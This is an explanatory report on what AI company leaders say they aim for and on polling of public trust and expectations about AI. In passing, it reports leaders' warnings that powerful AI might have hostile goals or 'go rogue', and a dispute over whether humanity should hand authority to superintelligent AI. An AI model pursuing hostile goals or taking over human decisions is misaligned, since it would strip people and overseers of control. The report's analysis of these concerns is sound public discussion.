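# Public Opinion on the Future AI Developers Aim For, and Whether Distrust of AI Leaders Is a Safety or Legitimacy Problem

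## What do AI developers say they are aiming for?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook. The founders and executives who run these companies ("AI leaders" in this report) say they are building machines that will exceed human ability and remake science, work and government. Several have published essays about the world they expect to result. Surveys find that most people, especially in the United States, are wary of that world, think it is coming too fast and do not trust the people in charge of it.

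Two terms recur in the essays. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, such as a single system that could do the work of both an accountant and a patent lawyer. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI leaders use both terms loosely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of the labour market, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead.

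### Cures and abundance

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described what that might look like in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil had helped popularize the word "singularity" twenty years earlier by predicting that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Altman describes a gradual change in which AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots and data centres, and the price of machine intelligence falls towards the price of the electricity that runs it. He writes that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and "good governance", people can in theory have anything else.

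Amodei gives a more specific picture in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it would speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, on the scale of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after the discoveries became possible. Talent therefore seems to be the scarce input, and much more of it could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more. He doubts that the rate could rise a hundredfold, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the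 results of others.

That gives fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten years. Amodei says the results would include treatments for nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of 150 years. The weakest step in his argument is the one from history. Scientists overlooked CRISPR's uses for 25 years, but it is a guess that more intelligence would have found them sooner. Amodei acknowledges that he is guessing and says the details will almost certainly prove wrong. He has kept to the main claim, however, and repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

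Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out a rival aim in a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that serves their own aims, and he contrasts this with unnamed competitors who, he says, would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on handouts from the proceeds. He acknowledges that superintelligence will raise new safety problems and that Meta will have to be careful about which systems it releases openly. OpenAI has since adopted a similar aim. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

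### Work, ownership and who decides

The essays are much vaguer about how people will live once advanced AI exists. Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go away, but says the world will get richer so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never have afforded. He also says people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and points out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake.

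Amodei is less confident. He argues that as long as AI does only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and keeps people employed. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this no longer holds, and then "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentions a universal basic income as a possible part of the answer. He also suggests an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people by deciding what to reward, using judgments ultimately derived from human values. He adds that nobody has yet done a good job of envisioning the solution. He worries less about what people will do all day than about what they will live on, since most people are already not the best in the world at anything and still enjoy swimming or video games.

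OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki recently wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They think people will have a lasting role in deciding what is worth doing. The same document includes an internal forecast that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. These statements are consistent, because a company can build AI that can do a job without wanting it to take every such job. But Altman and Pachocki don't explain what would stop an employer from using the AI anyway, and they admit that commercial and national competitive pressures are hard to escape.

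On who decides, the AI leaders all defer to the public in general terms. Altman wrote in 2025 that users should have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on", and that the sooner the world starts discussing those bounds the better. By his own account that discussion was already late, since the essay opens by announcing that "the takeoff has started". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) went further. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralized way, and that key decisions should be settled by democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". He did not specify which decisions, or whether people could vote against building superintelligence at all. OpenAI also has a team, led by Dean Ball, that works on what should change in politics. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026), writing only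 for himself, says the team's overarching question is how "free society" should "be restructured" to preserve individual rights and agency.

Amodei thinks it dangerous to see companies "as unilaterally shaping the world". But his 2024 essay proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join. He grants that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". He also discusses people who refuse AI's benefits, which he calls "the opt-out problem". He does not think it right to coerce them, and he expects most of the resistance to fade because individuals usually adopt useful technologies eventually. He notes exceptions like nuclear power, where the choice is collective and political. Superintelligence looks like another exception, because even people who decline to use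 chatbots cannot opt out of an economy or a balance of military power that AI has transformed.

### The risks they concede

The developers who promise abundance have also warned of disaster from the start. In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. In 2023 the company warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. That year Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

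Amodei (2026) again gives the longest treatment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers what a national security adviser should fear if a country of fifty million geniuses appeared overnight. The geniuses might have hostile goals. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or "rogue corporate actor" might use them to seize power. Even if the geniuses were peaceful, they could put masses of people out of work or radically concentrate wealth, and the speed of change could destabilize societies in unforeseen ways. Amodei thinks the odds of coming through are good, but he finds it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough to handle such power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of those institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

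By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that building AI carefully was no longer enough and that developers must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Amodei's plan included giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and coordinating between companies and between governments. Altman supported the general idea, while other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Amodei says he builds AI because abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he added that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

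Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, accepted much of Amodei's account of the risks but objected to Amodei's role in addressing them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection applies even if Amodei is right about every risk he listed.

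### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. They think the same reasoning applies wherever AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures disease better than any person.

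Mills also collected Amodei's public remarks. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival AI leaders took the opposite position, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future", and at a *New York Times* conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

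Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought Axios had conflated letting AI govern with letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a piece of software from start to finish. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea"; his view of the second was mixed. He in turn accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

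Amodei spoke only for himself in his denial, so it did not address Mills's central claim, which was about Amodei's employees. That claim rests on anonymous sources, although Ball, who works for a competitor, told Axios that the expectation is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, among people who welcome it and people who don't. Amodei also did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

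Most of those remarks fit his distinction. Driving is a task, and in the 2024 essay he explicitly said he was not suggesting replacing judges with AI. The economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people fits less well. Amodei offered it as one option among several, all with "tons of possible problems", but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, so completing a task is hardest to distinguish from governing where the stakes are highest. Altman has the same difficulty, since he promises human control while working to automate the research that will shape later systems. Castro thought the leaders might be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggested, which seems right.

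They had commercial reasons to sound further apart. Anthropic had held its initial public offering the week before, and Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of ceding decisions was feeding a public backlash.

### Trust and legitimacy

Arguments about that backlash tend to confuse whether people trust AI leaders with whether those leaders deserve trust. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on someone whose conduct that person cannot fully check, as when a patient types her symptoms into a chatbot because the company has promised to keep them private. *Trustworthiness* is being competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anyone trusts you. A company that keeps the symptoms private is trustworthy in that respect even if every customer suspects otherwise.

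Legitimacy divides in a similar way. Power has *descriptive legitimacy* when people accept it as rightful, and *normative legitimacy* when it is rightful, whether or not people accept it. A king whose subjects believe that God appointed him has descriptive legitimacy, but on most modern views he lacks normative legitimacy. According to many political philosophers, one way to earn normative legitimacy is *public justification*, which means giving the people affected by a use of power reasons that they could reasonably accept. For example, a council that closes a street to cars and shows residents figures on child deaths there has given them such a reason, even if they dislike the detour.

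Most evidence on public trust in AI leaders comes from surveys, which recruit people in two main ways. For a probability panel, the pollster selects people at random from the whole population. For an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, and the pollster then weights their answers to make the group resemble the population.

Distrust of AI leaders raises two largely separate questions, one about safety and one about legitimacy. Distrust could make AI development more dangerous, for instance if people dismiss a true warning because of who gave it, or safer, if it prompts legislators to act. Whether it has these effects is a causal question that evidence can directly inform. Whether distrust shows that developers lack the right to proceed is a moral question. Even if Anthropic could prove that its next model would never harm anyone, someone who had never agreed to a new economy could still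 ask who gave the company the authority to bring one about. Polls can show that people do not accept that authority, meaning that it lacks descriptive legitimacy, but concluding that the authority is not rightful requires a further argument about what companies owe the people whose lives they change.

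## How does the public expect AI to turn out?

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked a probability panel of US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned and 9% were more excited, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The table shows the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited.

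| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during ChatGPT's first year. The national figure has hardly moved since, because a 12-point fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 has roughly offset a further 13-point rise among adults under 30. Young adults used to be the least worried group, and now only the over-65s are more worried.

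Concern about jobs is the most likely reason for the change among young adults. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 now think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

In a yearly survey, Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think so fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew found almost no improvement between 2023 and 2025, so it is unclear how much attitudes softened. The two pollsters do agree about young adults. In Gallup's survey, 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

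Most of Gallup's other respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which interviews people by telephone, did not offer that middle answer. In March 2026, 55% of its 1,397 respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said more good than harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eleven months earlier, the split was 44% to 38%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American surveys and found that the percentages varied with the wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

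### Worse for society than for oneself

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. Forty per cent expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). People were less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Many expected equally positive and negative effects or were unsure.

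In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults online, asking about AI's risks and benefits separately. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale for AI's risk to society, but only 24% did so for the risk to themselves. About 25% gave a high rating to AI's benefits for society, and about the same share did so for its benefits to themselves. Americans therefore expect AI to harm them less than it harms other people, but to benefit them about as much.

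People are also more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, while only 30% of workers are worried that it will make their own job obsolete. Some of this gap may be wishful thinking, but the two answers need not conflict. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the people who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who felt safe. Some harms also affect society without affecting anyone in particular, such as an election in which voters can't tell which recordings are real. The share of workers worried about their own jobs has risen, though, from 21% in April 2025.

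Few people share Altman's confidence that new jobs will replace old ones. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. When Gallup asked about the next 10 years, 79% expected fewer. Americans are also more likely to think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries (51%) than narrow it (7%), according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

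Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from its own probability panel in September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Pew found nearly the same in February, when 63% said too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

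People are more optimistic about some uses of AI than about AI in general. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in health care and 43% said more good than harm, but for education the split was 64% to 27%. Eom and colleagues found that 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Someone may welcome AI in science but dread it in education, so their answer to a question about AI in general may depend on which use they have in mind.

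### Hopes and fears

The most detailed ranking of these hopes and fears comes from the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series that the AI company Anthropic (2026) hired the polling firm YouGov to conduct. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online opt-in panel in November and December 2025.

Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. Technological progress and making life easier tied at 23%. Using AI for therapy or to relieve loneliness came near the bottom.

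Respondents rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for hopes, so they don't show that Americans fear job loss more than they hope for cures. Respondents could pick only three hopes, but they could say they were worried about any number of harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried."

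People worried more about criminals, governments and terrorists misusing AI than about AI "going rogue", the danger many AI safety researchers stress. Still, every harm on the list, including AI going rogue, worried at least a quarter of respondents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A computer scientist who worked on that poll said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Most people say extinction concerns them when a pollster asks about it, but they more often pick familiar dangers from a list.

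Anthropic has a stake in these results. It sells AI, chose which hopes and fears to list, and published the results alongside its own policy proposals. Curing disease is also the benefit that Amodei promotes most. Still, the main results are consistent with other polls. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all find that most people expect AI to destroy jobs, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned about jobs. The exact order of the less popular hopes deserves less weight because it depends more on the other options listed.

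Only about a fifth of people who worried about becoming dependent on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Most people who fear depending on AI therefore don't yet depend on it, perhaps because the fear leads them to avoid it.

### Which Americans worry most

Women are more wary of AI than men. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it. Income is related mainly to excitement. In households earning more than $200,000, 52% of people were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29% in households earning less than $50,000, but the two groups were about equally concerned. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than those who said they knew hardly anything to be excited (44% to 12%), and also to be very concerned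 (50% to 31%). People can be both excited and concerned, although Pew asks them each year to weigh one against the other.

Americans divide by party on some questions about AI but not others. Eom and colleagues found almost no gap in October 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI's risk to society as high. Job loss was the top fear in both parties in Anthropic's survey. But Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI development is moving too quickly.

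Part of this gap may come from views about who is in office. Pew has asked twice how confident people are that the US government can regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys. The parties also differ on competition with China. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important that the US lead the world in AI. Someone who believes the country is in a race has a reason to mind the speed less. The same reasoning fits young adults, since only 26% of those under 30 thought leading was that important, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

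*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, adults over 50 were more concerned about AI than adults under 35 were. In Greece, 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger were more concerned than excited. The gap was already small in the United States, and concern among young Americans has risen by eight points since.

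### Rising use without rising approval

Americans' use of AI and their resistance to it have both grown, although Amodei expects most of the resistance to fade because people usually adopt useful technologies in the end. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points.

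One reason is that people can find chatbots useful and still think AI will be bad for the country. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity. The personal benefits are narrow, though, as most users say chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or their relationships.

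People also have little choice about some of their AI use. Sixty per cent of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which often appear without the user requesting them. A student who thinks chatbots are ruining education may still use one if her classmates do, because refusing would lower her grades without improving anyone else's education. An office worker whose colleagues now use AI to write reports in half the time faces similar pressure.

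Better AI can also make people more afraid of it. Gallup found that Americans have become less likely to say that AI performs worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice. Meanwhile, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. A chatbot that drafts a competent contract saves a junior lawyer an afternoon, but it may also make her wonder whether the firm will need junior lawyers. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less.

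The best evidence on the other side is that people who use AI heavily worry less. Anthropic found that 54% of those who used it at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. The figures for cognitive dependency were 46% and 62%. Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience might calm people by showing them AI's limits or by teaching them skills that make them more valuable.

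That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because people chose whether to use AI. Those who already liked technology probably started using AI first, and those who feared it had a reason to stay away. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and at home, said they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic says their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Daily users may also tend to have jobs in which AI is more useful than threatening.

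Even if AI use caused all of the difference, wider use would not change public opinion much. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and daily users in Anthropic's survey were 16 points less worried about job loss. If every new user had become that much less worried, national worry would have fallen by 16% of 16 points, or less than three points. Over the same period, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points. The measures don't match exactly, since trying a chatbot differs from using one at work every day, and expecting job losses differs from worrying about them. But companies that hope familiarity will win the public over would need a much larger effect than this. To test for one, researchers would have to give some people access at random, or follow the same people before and after they started using AI.

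### Differences between countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a 25-country Pew survey in spring 2025, which included 28,333 adults outside the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 50% of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median across the countries was 34%, with medians of 16% more excited than concerned and 42% equally concerned and excited. Concern outweighed excitement in every surveyed country except Israel and South Korea, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*.

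Other surveys suggest more optimism, especially in Asia. Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of them said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said these products and services made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reported an even larger contrast in a five-country survey on whether people embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. In China, 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States.

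Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI, and found that Americans were the most likely of all to think AI would make their country's economy worse. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's benefits to society outweigh its risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026, according to Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). But between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

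Two surveys published in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, show that public opinion about AI depends heavily on the question asked. In Gallup's survey, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though worry was high in Western countries and trust varied widely (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew's survey found that more people expected AI to cause job loss than job growth, and that people were also pessimistic about its effect on economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These findings are compatible, since people can feel positive about a technology that they expect to eliminate jobs.

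Some of the enthusiasm that polls find in poorer countries comes from how pollsters recruit respondents. Ipsos does most of its interviewing online, which in a country like Indonesia leaves out many people who are poor, rural or old. Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and found 32% more concerned than excited and 14% more excited than concerned. The two pollsters also asked different questions, so sampling is probably not the whole explanation. In India, where Pew also went door to door, only 14% of adults had heard a lot about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. An online survey would miss many of these people and so understate how many Indians are indifferent to AI.

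The largest recent study of trust has the same weakness. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Trust and use were high in India, China and Nigeria, but Stanford HAI cautions that the study was online and that its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The researchers say the differences between countries hold after they control for age and education, which helps, but they can't use those controls to learn what people without internet access think.

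However, an older survey with wider coverage found distrust of AI concentrated in low-income regions, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. In 2021, Gallup polled 125,000 people in 121 countries for the World Risk Poll. Overall, 39% thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28% thought it would mostly harm them. The poll predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed, but it is a reason to doubt that poverty itself makes people keen on AI.

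Sampling can't fully explain the gap between countries. Pew drew random samples in both South Korea and the United States and still found three times as much concern among Americans. China is harder to judge because Pew's 25-country survey did not include it, and people there may hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. But even if Edelman missed a quarter of Chinese adults and none of them embraced AI, the share embracing it would fall only from 54% to about 40%, still more than twice the American figure.

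Trust in government is a more promising explanation. In the Ipsos data, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it. But either attitude could lead to the other, since someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless will also think it easy to regulate. Trust also doesn't reliably predict which countries are more concerned. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, half the American share in the same survey, yet slightly fewer Greeks than Americans were mainly concerned about AI.

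People's experience of economic growth might also matter, though it doesn't fit every country's answers. Koreans in their sixties have seen new industries turn a poor country into a rich one, while Greeks and Italians in their thirties have known mostly stagnation, and Koreans are less worried about AI than Greeks or Italians. But Japan has also stagnated for much of the past three decades, and only 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned. The American economy has grown faster than those of most rich countries, yet Americans are among the most worried. National growth may be the wrong measure, because people who doubt they will share in the gains have little reason to look forward to them.

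## Why do the public and AI insiders expect different things?

People who build or study AI are far more hopeful about it than the public. The two groups may disagree about facts, such as how quickly AI will improve, or about values, such as whether faster science is worth the loss of familiar kinds of work. Their interests may also differ, because a program that enriches a software company can put its customers' employees out of work. Evidence could settle a disagreement about facts, but evidence that a program works well won't reassure a clerk who expects to lose her job to it. The surveys suggest that insiders and the public disagree about facts, mainly about how capable AI will soon be, but that this explains little of the public's disapproval.

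### Experts, executives and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports how 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions in 2024. The experts were people in the United States who had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences and who confirmed that their work related to AI. They included both university researchers and company employees. Pew had no reliable data on the makeup of the whole profession and so could not weight the experts' answers to match it. The expert results therefore describe only those who replied. The table shows percentages of each group.

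| Answer | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24 | 76 |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43 | 15 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 | 39 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56 | 25 |
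| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55 | 57 |

Experts were as worried as the public about misinformation and bias, and only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections. The groups differed most over AI's effect on work and whether they would personally benefit. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers, but experts were more pessimistic about some other jobs. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because experts knew more about self-driving vehicles.

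In a survey by the nonprofit Just Capital, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public thought AI would be net positive for society, according to Quartz. Quartz doesn't give the sample sizes or the exact question, so the order of the groups is more informative than the percentages. The public's 58% is much higher than Pew's 17%, but Pew let people answer that AI's effects would be equally positive and negative, or that they weren't sure. Many people who are torn about AI would probably choose one of those answers if offered, and some would otherwise call it a net benefit.

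### What Anthropic's staff expect

Neither survey shows whether the groups disagree because they expect different things from the technology. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in August 2026 by giving Anthropic's staff and the public mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the samples. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from its online opt-in panel and weighted them to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all its departments and did not weight their answers.

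Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

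The public's 39% leaves out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, still less than half the figure for staff.

The groups were even further apart about their own work. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The average answers were 75% and 28%. Some of this gap comes from differences between jobs, since a roofer and a programmer could agree about what AI will be able to do and still give very different answers. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that workers in skilled trades, production and transport gave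 the lowest estimates, while people in technology, business and finance gave higher ones. But different jobs can't explain the 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries, because that question means the same thing whatever job a person has.

Experience probably explains more. The groups agree about which tasks AI can do today, but they report very different benefits from using it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

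Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, and that what happens there may happen elsewhere later. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have evidence that most people haven't seen yet. But many of them are programmers using their own company's product, and AI is particularly good at programming, so their experience is a better guide to other software companies than to hospitals or building sites.

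The study's most important finding is that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that plotting one answer against the other gave lines with nearly the same slope for the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public connect automation to unemployment in much the same way, but differ over how much automation is coming.

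Anthropic's staff are optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about jobs. According to IT之家, most of them expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. The current rate is 4.2%. If better information led more Americans to share the staff's view of AI's future abilities, and their views about how automation affects employment stayed the same, they would expect more job losses, and AI could become less popular.

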